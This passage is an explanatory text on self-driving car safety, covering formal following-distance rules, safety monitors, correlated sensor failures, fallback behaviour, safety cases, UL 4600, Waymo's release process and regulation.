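### Hazards nobody thinks of

All these methods rely on people, who can list only what they can imagine. Leveson and Thomas say that their four ways for a command to be unsafe are provably complete, but that claim covers only the four categories, which the table gives the analyst in advance. The analyst still has to think of the contexts in which a command would be unsafe, and there is no proof that a list of those is complete.

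The overlap between two searches gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the collision-avoidance study, STPA found 11 of the 19 distinct hazards that FMEA had found, or 58 percent. If the 22 hazards STPA found were also 58 percent of all the hazards, there were about 38 in total. The two analysts found 30 between them, so they would have missed about eight. The true number is probably higher, because a hazard that is hard for one person to imagine is likely to be hard for another.

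Checklists and structured formats can help analysts notice hazards they might otherwise miss. UL 4600, a standard for safety cases, contains long lists of things to consider. John Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a fixed structure for writing down causes, so that reviewers can look for gaps. Once hazards have been identified, software can help turn them into simulations. Shekar and Arab gave a language model hazards described in plain words and had it write the simulation code. In a check of 200 scenarios, about 92 percent matched the description. This method can quickly produce many versions of a listed hazard, but it doesn't reveal hazards missing from the list.

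Engineers can also write rules that work without anyone foreseeing the cause. Cruise could have required the car to stay still after a collision until the software had located everyone it had been tracking nearby. That would have been enough even if nobody had foreseen how the software would misplace the woman under the car, because the software had been tracking her until after the Nissan hit her. The rule would sometimes make the car block a lane for no reason, and it would not protect someone the software had never recognised as a person, such as Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

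## Provable safety rules and checks during operation

Some engineers write safety rules as equations, so that they can prove what a car that obeys them will never do.

The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns five common-sense driving rules into mathematics. Drivers shouldn't hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on right of way. They should take care where the view is limited, and avoid any crash they can avoid without causing another.

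### A safe following distance

To avoid hitting the car in front, a car needs enough room to stop if that car suddenly brakes. RSS assumes a bad case, in which the car behind is speeding up at that moment and takes some time to respond. The minimum safe distance is:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| vᵣ | Speed of the car behind | 20 m/s (about 45 mph) |
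| v_f | Speed of the car in front | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind | 1 s |
| a | The most it accelerates during the response | 3 m/s² |
| b | The least it brakes afterwards | 4 m/s² |
| B | The most the car in front brakes | 8 m/s² |

During its response time, the car behind covers 21.5 metres and reaches 23 m/s. It then needs 23²/8, or 66.1 metres, to stop. The car in front stops in 20²/16, or 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. If the formula gives a negative number, the safe distance is zero.

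A two-second gap at this speed is only 40 metres. The next table shows how changing one value at a time affects the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour, if all were 5 metres long and kept exactly the safe distance.

| Change | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63 m | 1,060 |
| Car in front can brake at 10 m/s² | 68 m | 990 |
| Car in front can stop instantly | 88 m | 780 |
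| Car behind responds in 0.5 s | 43 m | 1,500 |
| Car behind brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 41 m | 1,580 |

Assuming that the car in front can brake harder makes the rule safer, but it requires longer gaps, so fewer cars fit on the road. If the rule assumes 8 m/s² and the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², the car behind could hit it at about 14 mph. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values determine what one driver may reasonably assume about another. A company can also shorten the gap by improving its own car's response or brakes, without assuming anything more about other drivers.

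### What the proof establishes

A situation becomes dangerous when the gap between two cars falls below the safe distance. The car behind must then accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and afterwards brake at b or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The safe distance is long enough that the car can't hit the one in front while responding this way. Since a collision also can't happen before the situation becomes dangerous, applying this argument to each dangerous period proves that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front.

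*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof for movement along the lane, with each logical step checked by software called a theorem prover. A mistake in the algebra is unlikely, so most of the doubt is about the assumptions. The proof assumes that the car knows the true positions and speeds of others, that its brakes work, and that the car in front does not brake harder than B or roll backwards. The rule also depends on a response time that someone chose, as does the attentive-driver model that Waymo uses as a pass mark.

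Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explicitly exclude hardware failures, software faults and sensing mistakes from the proof. It therefore doesn't cover the Tempe crash, because Uber's software kept losing track of how Elaine Herzberg was moving across the road, and a safety rule would have needed that information. The response time also has to include the delay before the brakes take hold. Uber had limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching a deceleration of 4 m/s² would have taken 0.8 seconds, leaving 0.2 seconds of a one-second response time for everything else.

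RSS also defines "safe" narrowly. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, but a car surrounded by traffic can't prevent another driver from swerving into it. When passing parked vehicles, the car may assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly run into its path. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain that some such assumption is necessary because traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked vehicle as certain to hide a child. But a car making this assumption could obey the rule and still hit a child who ran out from behind an SUV, as happened in Santa Monica.

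Koopman and colleagues, whose research Intel supported, also found that the distance formula doesn't rule out every collision. It compares only where the two cars stop, so the distance it gives can be too short to prevent a collision before then. If the car behind brakes at 8 m/s² and the one in front at only 4, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of 4.6 metres. But the gap would shrink by 9.6 metres before the cars' speeds matched, so they would collide while both were still moving.

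The original proof assumes that the car behind has weaker brakes than the car in front, so it does not cover a car behind with stronger brakes. This case matters because automated cars may well brake better than the cars they follow. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation to cover it.

### A simple monitor over a complex planner

Proving a rule safe doesn't prove that a neural network will follow it. Engineers can address this with run-time assurance, in which the network drives while a much simpler monitor checks for violations and overrides it when necessary. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a version that uses RSS, with a complex planner, a simple fallback controller, and a monitor that switches control between them.

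Suppose a car is 70 metres behind another, with both travelling at 20 m/s. The safe distance is 63 metres, so the planner keeps control. The car in front then slows to 15 m/s. Because it now needs less room to stop, the safe distance rises to about 74 metres, and the monitor detects a violation.

**Switching.** The monitor transfers control from the planner to the fallback controller. Sensing, switching and the build-up of braking must all fit within the response time in the formula.

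The fallback controller brakes as the rule requires. Control returns to the planner once the gap exceeds the safe distance by some margin. Without this margin, control could switch back and forth many times a second.

This arrangement makes software updates easier because engineers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof, as long as the monitor, the fallback and the assumptions behind them stay the same. But a monitor that intervenes too readily will brake the car unnecessarily, which may get it hit from behind.

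The monitor can also fail. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) modelled a car whose driving policy, including its monitor, sometimes responded wrongly to a detected hazard. At one assumed failure rate, the car had more than a 3 percent chance of an accident in 9,100 hours of driving. At a tenth of that rate, the chance was well below 1 percent. Perception failures had less effect, but in those runs the researchers assumed that the car always noticed an overlooked hazard after a short delay and never crashed before then.

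### Whether the monitor shares the planner's blind spots

A monitor that uses the same list of objects as the planner is also affected by errors in that list. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, the monitor has no distance to check and leaves the planner in control.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. In about half, they altered the information passing from the perception software to the controls. Missing objects, blind regions, phantom objects and delays all made collisions significantly more likely. A monitor that received only this altered information could not have detected the errors.

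A better monitor would have its own sensor and check for something simpler, such as whether anything solid is in the way. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have provided such a separate check in Tempe, but Uber had switched it off. A monitor that doesn't need to identify objects can detect a person whom the main software fails to recognise, but it may also brake for steam or a plastic bag.

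### Why two channels can fail together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three sensing systems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The target is at most about one dangerous sensing mistake per billion hours. By their calculation, testing each system for roughly 100,000 hours could be enough, because at least two would have to make the same mistake at the same time. The calculation holds only if the systems' errors are nearly independent.

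Suppose two channels each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. But some scenes are hard for both, such as when low sun dazzles the camera and a parked van hides most of the pedestrian from the lidar. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Ordinary scenes | Hard scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters | 99.9% | 0.1% | 100% |
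| Each channel misses | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Both miss | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4,000 |

Both channels now miss the pedestrian at the same time 250 times as often as multiplying their separate miss rates suggests. Neither channel affects the other, and their errors are independent within each kind of scene. The errors are correlated overall because both channels miss more often in the same few difficult scenes.

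Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a general formula. If each channel fails with a small probability p, and ρ is now the correlation between their failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always fail together), then:

Chance that both fail ≈ ρp + p²

In the example, the correlation is about 0.25. Even a very weak correlation matters when failures are rare. If each channel fails once in 100,000 cases and the correlation is 0.01, both fail together once in 10 million cases, instead of once in 10 billion if the failures were independent.

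Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between the errors of pairs of small networks that classified letters and pictures. Training the networks on separate data helped somewhat, while changing their design made little difference. These results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, whose errors have more varied causes. But the researchers calculated that showing the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing the whole system directly, so redundancy removes the need for huge tests only if there is another good reason to believe the errors are independent.

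Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a physical reason, that different sensors make different mistakes. Metal objects can give radar false readings but are unlikely to trouble a camera. In fog, a camera tends to miss objects and lidar tends to report ones that aren't there. This is a good argument for mixing sensors, but it doesn't cover every shared cause of error. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) list poor alignment, timing mismatches and combinations of faults. If a camera and a lidar are slightly misaligned, each may produce a clear picture, but combining their data gives the wrong position for a pedestrian. Possenti and colleagues also point out that combining sensors can hide a failing one without identifying it.

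### Detecting the edge of the ODD

A proof holds only for the conditions assumed in its calculations, and road conditions vary widely. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe following distances for two cars travelling at 25 m/s. The distances ranged from 1.4 metres, when the rear car has much better braking, to 727 metres, when the rear car is on ice and the front car has good grip. People would not accept a car that always kept 727 metres back.

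One proposal is to divide the operational design domain (ODD) into small zones, each with its own limits on grip, slope and other conditions, and to prove the safety rule separately for each zone. The car then has to work out which zone it is in. If it leaves all of them, it enters a defensive mode, which usually means stopping.

Some ODD limits are easy to enforce. A map shows whether a street is inside the service area, so the software can refuse a route that leaves it. Limits on rain and fog are harder to enforce because the car has to judge how badly they affect its sensors. A car not designed for ice may not detect it until the tyres slip, and by then the car is already outside its ODD.

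The car therefore has to act on indirect signs. Koopman and colleagues suggest that it could test its brakes occasionally and slow down before a bridge in near-freezing weather. It could also switch to a very low speed limit when a ball rolls into the road, since a child may follow. They also propose starting with cars that drive below 20 km/h in many conditions, and allowing higher speeds only in zones that engineers have checked.

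### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is usually a good fallback on a quiet street, but elsewhere it can create a hazard. A driver travelling at 65 mph who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 104 metres to stop, even with firm braking on a dry road. If a car has stopped in the lane just beyond a bend, the driver may not see it in time.

| Where the fault occurs | Danger of stopping at once | Usually safer response | What must still work |
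|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway lane | Another vehicle hits the car at speed | Drive to the shoulder or next exit | Steering, power and a view to the side |
| Rail crossing | A train hits the car | Clear the tracks, then stop | Power for a few more seconds |
| Drone over a street | The drone falls on someone | Fly to a clear landing site | Enough motors, battery and navigation |

A fallback that always brakes at once would leave a car on the tracks if it was already driving over a railway crossing. A 5-metre car moving at 5 m/s needs only 3 seconds to clear a crossing 10 metres wide. The car should also wait before the crossing until there is room beyond it. A drone needs to turn back while it still has enough charge to reach a landing site, because hovering uses up the battery.

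The fault that triggers a fallback may also disable it. A car could keep an up-to-date stopping path on a backup computer in case the main one fails. The path would be usable for only a few seconds, since another vehicle might move into it.

Fallback rules can also conflict. The Cruise crash suggests that a car should stay still if someone may be underneath it, but staying still on a rail crossing could kill the person the rule is meant to protect. Engineers have to decide in advance which danger takes priority, and the software has to detect which dangers are present.

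### Mass stopping in San Francisco

A fallback that is safe for one car can fail when hundreds use it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights. Some stopped in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them (Fortune, 2025).

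The cars were designed to treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and the outage produced so many requests that a backlog formed.

A small overload can cause long waits. Suppose ten people can each answer three requests a minute, and cars send 40 requests a minute. The queue grows by ten a minute, so after 15 minutes 150 cars are waiting and the next one waits five minutes. Waymo says its checks worked in smaller outages, but this invented example shows how such checks could fail in a large one.

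The power cut was a common cause of failure across the fleet. It also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so cars could need help when it was harder to reach. The stopped cars got in each other's way. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

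Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It is now giving them information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The cars may also have difficulty receiving the outage information if the phone network has failed too.

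## The safety case and its independent review

Before opening a robotaxi service, a company may have crash statistics, simulation results and lists of hazards that each leave some doubt. In a document called a safety case, the company explains why this evidence, taken together, is good enough. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, note that other industries often wrote their safety cases only after a disaster.

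A safety case starts from a claim, a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops for people lying in the road". The evidence for the claim might be a test result, a crash record or an analysis. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is easy to leave out because the people who collected the evidence usually think the connection is obvious.

### A small case for one district at night

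A hypothetical company wants to run 50 robotaxis in one district between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., on streets with a 25 mph limit and never in snow or fog. It already runs a service in the neighboring district. Its main claim is that the new service poses no unreasonable risk under these conditions. No single test could show that, so the company divides the claim into smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Remaining doubt |
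|---|---|---|---|
| The cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers | 5 million driverless miles at night next door, with 4 injury crashes against 15 expected for human drivers | Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap | The new district may be harder, and older software drove many of the miles |
| The cars avoid any pedestrian whom an attentive driver would avoid | 20,000 simulated runs and 200 on a dark track, all successful | The simulation varies gaps and speeds, and the track tests real cameras | The simulated darkness may be unrealistic, and 200 clean track runs still allow a failure rate of 1.5% |
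| After a collision, a car stays still until it has located everyone nearby | A hazard analysis, and tests of the rule that came from it | The analysis covers every command that could move the car | Nobody may have thought of some way for the rule to fail |
| Remote staff answer within 10 seconds | Six months of night-shift logs | The same staff will serve both districts | A power cut could bring hundreds of requests at once |

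The mileage supports the claim only if the new district is no harder to drive in at night. Suppose a reviewer finds that its street lamps are twice as far apart and that several bars close at 2 a.m. The company then also needs to show that the cars detect pedestrians just as well between the lamps. It could test this by driving the streets with safety drivers and measuring how far away the cars first detect people.

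Different kinds of evidence can make up for each other's weaknesses. The track tests can cover people in dark clothing, whom the cars rarely met in the neighbouring area, while the mileage can reveal everyday faults that nobody put in the simulator. But some hazards can be missing from all of the evidence. If nobody thought of a person sitting on the kerb behind an open car door, the hazard analysis and the simulation will both leave her out, and the cars may not have met anyone like her in 5 million miles.

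Small doubts also add up. If the company is 95 percent sure of each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 81 percent sure that all four are true.

### What UL 4600 asks for

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) published UL 4600, which it developed with Koopman, on 1 April 2020. The standard applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety argument covering topics such as risk analysis, design, testing, data and the people who interact with the vehicle. Companies can choose their own technology and design process.

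UL 4600 sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Koopman wrote with the law professor William Widen, points out that under the standard a vehicle is safe if its risk is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The company that writes the case therefore has a lot of freedom to decide what "safe" means. One company could promise to be as safe as the average human driver and another to be ten times safer, and both could conform to the standard.

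An independent assessor has to check the safety case, but the assessor can be an employee of the company. Koopman's unofficial guide, *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, explains that the assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence. Experts within the development team make the detailed technical assessment. The company doesn't have to show the case to anyone outside, and the assessor's report states how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing what it contains. Conformity is therefore good evidence that a company has considered the right topics, but much weaker evidence that its vehicles are safe.

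### Noticing when a claim has become false

A claim in a safety case can become false after a service opens because the software, the streets or the people have changed. UL 4600 therefore requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show when a claim no longer holds.

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives a stricter definition, which Koopman developed with the engineer Aaron Kane. An indicator needs a measured quantity, a threshold and a claim that becomes false when the measurement crosses the threshold. "Camera 1 misses 1 percent of pedestrians" is not an indicator, because whether 1 percent is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect. How smoothly a car takes corners usually isn't one either, because it mostly affects comfort.

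Many indicators work only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may fall within that rate. The company has to look at the fleet's history to tell whether the rate has been exceeded.

Suppose the night service claims that its cars pass within a metre of a pedestrian at over 10 mph at most once per 100,000 miles. The fleet drives 20,000 miles a week, so the claim allows for about two passes in ten weeks. The company sets the threshold at six passes in that period. A fleet that only just meets the claim would reach six by chance less than 2 percent of the time, while a fleet with four times the claimed rate would reach it about 81 percent of the time. A lower threshold would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms.

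Like other counts of near misses, this one leaves out any pedestrian the car's software fails to detect. The company could have people watch a random sample of the video and count the pedestrians missing from the log. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) similarly suggest "meta-SPIs" to monitor whether the indicators work as expected. They also note that UL 4600 and related publications give many examples of indicators but often don't explain how these contribute to safety.

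An indicator should catch a change like Waymo's school-bus fault. Comparing the cars' logs with footage from cameras on the buses might have revealed the fault before the video from Atlanta did.

### Waymo's published approach

The main claim in Waymo's safety case is "absence of unreasonable risk". ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The definition doesn't give a numerical limit, so the company has to choose one.

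In their 2023 paper, Favarò and colleagues explain how Waymo builds its safety case. For each testing method, the company sets an acceptance criterion and argues that the criterion is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the cars meet it. One method uses simulations to compare the cars with a model of an attentive driver. Waymo has to defend its choice of that driver as the standard and show that the simulations are realistic. This method covers only dangers that someone else creates, so Waymo needs other methods for dangers that its own cars create.

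*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to approve new software. They include predicted collision rates, obedience to traffic law, behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists, cybersecurity, and how often cars get stranded. An expert responsible for each assessment method writes a report on the new release. A committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides.

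The board can also attach conditions, such as releasing the software to part of the fleet first, limiting how many miles the fleet may drive, or allowing more of those miles in one city than in another. Waymo then monitors whether the cars perform as predicted. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) already described this monitoring.

No formula combines the twelve results. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet calculate a single total risk from such different sources, so the decision rests on judgement. None of the criteria formally outranks the others, although a single event has sometimes blocked or restricted a deployment. Relying on judgement is sensible, because a single score could let a low crash rate hide dangerous behaviour around school buses, but it makes the decision very hard for an outsider to check.

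Outsiders also can't see most of what went into the safety case. The 2025 paper leaves out Waymo's targets, and the 2023 paper is, in its own words, "a methods paper, not a results paper". A reader can learn that Waymo has targets for obeying traffic law, but not whether it would accept passing one stopped school bus in 100 or one in 100,000. Waymo also hasn't published the case's columns on the limitations of each argument and on rejected alternatives, which would probably be more useful to a critic than anything else in it. Liu and colleagues similarly describe the industry's disclosures as limited and its test protocols as largely inaccessible. The crash record is much easier to inspect, but it becomes available only after the release decision.

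Waymo has let one outside company, the testing and certification firm TÜV SÜD, review its process. According to Waymo (2025), TÜV SÜD reviewed the policies behind the safety case, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the programme follows industry guidance and an international standard for safety arguments. Waymo says TÜV SÜD also watched the remote assistance operation for several days and confirmed that the operation's policies and practices follow industry guidance.

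These audits covered how Waymo manages its safety work and did not establish that the cars are safe enough. Waymo announced them in November 2025, the month it finished installing its school-bus fix. Two months later, a remote assistant gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. Well-trained people make mistakes, so one wrong answer doesn't mean the audit was poor. But Waymo's account of the audit gives no error rate for its assistants, which would be better evidence of safety than whether their training follows good practice.

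Gatik, which is developing driverless delivery trucks, commissioned an outside audit of its safety case and said it would publish the findings, according to Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024).

### How much safer than people

A safety case needs a threshold for acceptable risk, and people have long disagreed about where to set it. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argue for releasing automated cars when they are only modestly safer than human drivers. They modelled policies that allow widespread use once the cars are 10, 75 or 90 percent safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that the earliest release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that, over the long term, it saved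 more lives than the stricter policies under every combination of conditions they explored.

Waiting for safer cars can lead to more deaths. About 35,000 people a year were dying on American roads when Kalra and Groves did this work. If cars that are 10 percent safer drove a fifth of all miles, they would prevent about 700 deaths a year. Cars that are 75 percent safer would prevent about 5,250. Suppose it takes ten years to make them that safe, and releasing the first cars early doesn't slow that progress. Waiting would then lead to about 7,000 more deaths with no benefit, and to even more if companies learn from having cars on the road.

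The argument is strong if the cars are 10 percent safer. But by Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing a 10 percent improvement by counting deaths would take about 51 billion miles, or about 245 years for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week. A regulator who sets the threshold at 10 percent therefore has to rely on predictions. If the cars were actually 10 percent more dangerous, they would cause about 700 extra deaths a year at the same level of use, and it could take a long time to find out.

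Early release may also slow adoption if it leads to a shocking crash. Despite its overall mileage, Cruise lost its driverless permits after one crash that it did not fully disclose to regulators.

Koopman and Widen argue that a lower average risk is not enough if the cars shift risk onto particular people or drive negligently. The following invented figures show deaths over the same distance.

| People killed | Human drivers | Automated cars |
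|---|---|---|
| In vehicles | 80 | 60 |
| Walking or cycling | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

These cars would meet the 10 percent threshold while killing 50 percent more pedestrians and cyclists, who get none of the benefit of riding in them.

Koopman and Widen also worry about risk to particular neighbourhoods. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of them cars getting in the way of emergency crews, and 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. This doesn't prove that robotaxis pose a higher risk there, since the district has an unusually large number of emergencies and the count doesn't account for miles driven. But a city-wide crash rate couldn't rule out a higher risk in one district.

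The argument about negligence is easier to apply. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire truck with its siren and lights on. A human driver who did the same couldn't escape blame by pointing to years of careful driving. NHTSA takes a similar view. It treated a driving automation system's rolling through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph as a safety defect, and it has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall safety against a particular fault. The same logic applied to Waymo's school-bus recall, which went ahead even though the company had reported no collisions.

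Koopman's demand would go too far as an absolute veto. If automated cars cut total deaths from 100 to 30 but deaths among motorcyclists rose from 1 to 2, keeping the cars off the road would save one motorcyclist but lead to 70 more deaths overall. The demand works better as a second test. A company would have to show that its cars are safer overall, and also look for groups for whom, and situations in which, they are less safe. It would then have to fix those problems or restrict the service until it could.

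Waymo seems to do well on part of this test, because its reported injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all more than 80 percent below the human benchmark. Neither test would measure every effect on public safety. Koopman and Widen note that robotaxis as safe as ordinary cars could still increase deaths by attracting passengers from buses and trains, which are much safer.

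### Deciding when the evidence is enough

People who test automated cars also find it hard to say when they have tested enough. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners for about an hour each. The practitioners came from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the UK, Japan and Belgium. Most worked for large vehicle manufacturers, and they had 2 to 12 years of experience with automated driving.

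The practitioners described many ways to produce evidence, including replaying recorded drives, generating new scenarios, running the software on its real hardware, and testing cars on tracks and public roads. They said much less about how they decide when to stop testing. Some used coverage measures or requirements set before testing began. One described releasing in stages, with a mileage target for each. Two relied partly on engineering experience when the stopping point was unclear, and two said that time and resources affected how much they tested.

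Song and colleagues grouped the difficulties into 13 challenges. The practitioners had practical ways to collect more scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but none reported a generally effective way to set an acceptance threshold or to write a safety argument for a learning-based system. One practitioner who already used structured safety arguments at work still found it hard to define "safe enough" in the top-level claim. Song and colleagues conclude that the most fundamental challenge is judging whether the evidence is sufficient, rather than producing more of it.

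The study had only nine participants, and the researchers recruited seven of them through their own contacts, so it can't show how common each difficulty is across the industry. None was based in the United States, so the findings may not reflect how American robotaxi companies make these decisions. Still, the main finding fits Waymo's account of its own process, in which experts weigh twelve results without a formula.

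### Arguing for the conclusion you want

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them usually know the conclusion before they start. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a robotaxi wants to conclude that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the handbook on STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Favarò and colleagues accept that this is a natural risk, and also mention the worry that a company will write the case afterwards and include only favourable results.

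The evidence for a safety claim can be one-sided even if nobody lies. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 video clips and has to support the claim that the software detects pedestrians at night. She may pick 500 clear examples and find that it detected everyone. If her manager asks her instead to prove the claim wrong, she will search the same clips for people in dark clothes, half hidden by vans, and may find 20 failures by the same software in an afternoon.

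One remedy is to make a safety case's authors write down their doubts. In Waymo's template, every argument has a space for its limitations and another for the alternatives the company considered and why it rejected them. This should help, but the authors can still fill those spaces with objections that are easy to answer. A reviewer could check for this by asking whether any recorded doubt has delayed a release or led to a new test.

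Independent assessors can also check a safety case. Waymo's safety case team is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks the case for bias. Internal reviewers know the system well and can see confidential data, but they work for the same company as the people who wrote the case. An outside assessor has more freedom to disagree, although a company that pays for the assessment can choose someone else next time. The assessor would be more independent if a regulator chose them and they could publish their main objections.

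A company also needs a safety management system, the policies and routines it uses to find risks, assign someone to deal with each one and check that they did. Without one, a doubt recorded in the safety case may go unresolved while the cars keep driving.

After the fatal Tempe crash in 2018, Uber changed its cars and supervised its safety drivers more closely. On 16 July 2019 it published its safety case framework for anyone to use, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. "We're not claiming we know everything," said Nat Beuse, Uber's head of safety. The NTSB recommended that Uber also finish setting up a safety management system.

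A good safety case might have exposed some of the problems before the crash. It would have had to claim that a safety driver would take over when the software failed. Uber could have checked this by measuring how long drivers looked away from the road, using cameras it already had. It had also caught drivers breaking its phone rules, which should have cast serious doubt on the claim. Uber would also have had to say what would stop the car if both the software and the driver failed, and it had no good answer because Volvo's automatic braking was switched off.

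This is easier to see with hindsight. Uber's later changes are good evidence that a company can learn from a crash investigation. But Uber sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer, before launching a driverless service, so there is no driverless crash record to show how well the changes would have worked.

### What regulators require

Some governments require evidence like this before cars go on sale or into service, while others mostly step in after problems appear. The table gives the main rules for each place.

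| Place | Before release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping | A national authority approves the type of vehicle | The manufacturer monitors its cars and reports critical incidents |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | An authority assesses the safety concept, audits the safety management system and has the vehicle tested | The manufacturer reports on safety in service |
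| UK | Pilot passenger services need a permit; full authorisation is due to begin in the second half of 2027 | Under the new law, regulators will be able to suspend an authorisation, and inspectors will investigate incidents |
| US federal government | The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal safety standards, which mostly cover conventional features | Companies report crashes, and NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls |
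| California | The DMV issues permits for testing and deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services | Either agency can suspend its permission |
| China | Companies need permission for road tests and for pilots of approved vehicles | Authorities can suspend a pilot |

Both the UN and the EU regulation use the phrase "absence of unreasonable risk" and take human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). Of the two, only the EU regulation ties its criteria to the conditions each system is designed for. It also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show this with 95 percent confidence by counting deaths, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 mph. A company seeking its first approval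 can't do that, so the authority has to judge the rest of the safety case. A broader UN regulation for automated driving was still a draft at the start of 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This is stricter than matching the average driver, because drunk and distracted drivers make the average worse. Someone still has to decide how quickly a careful and competent driver would react, as with Waymo's model of an attentive driver.

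The US federal government has no general requirement for a company to submit a safety case before it removes the human driver. In 2021, Waymo proposed a step in that direction: manufacturers would certify their own safety cases. States can ask for more. California, for example, requires Waymo to get authorisation from its Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers there.

Approval before release can catch a bad design before it hurts anyone, but the software keeps changing afterwards. The UN has a separate rule, Regulation 156, on how manufacturers manage updates. Waymo did not need federal approval for the August 2025 software release that caused some of its cars to pass stopped school buses.
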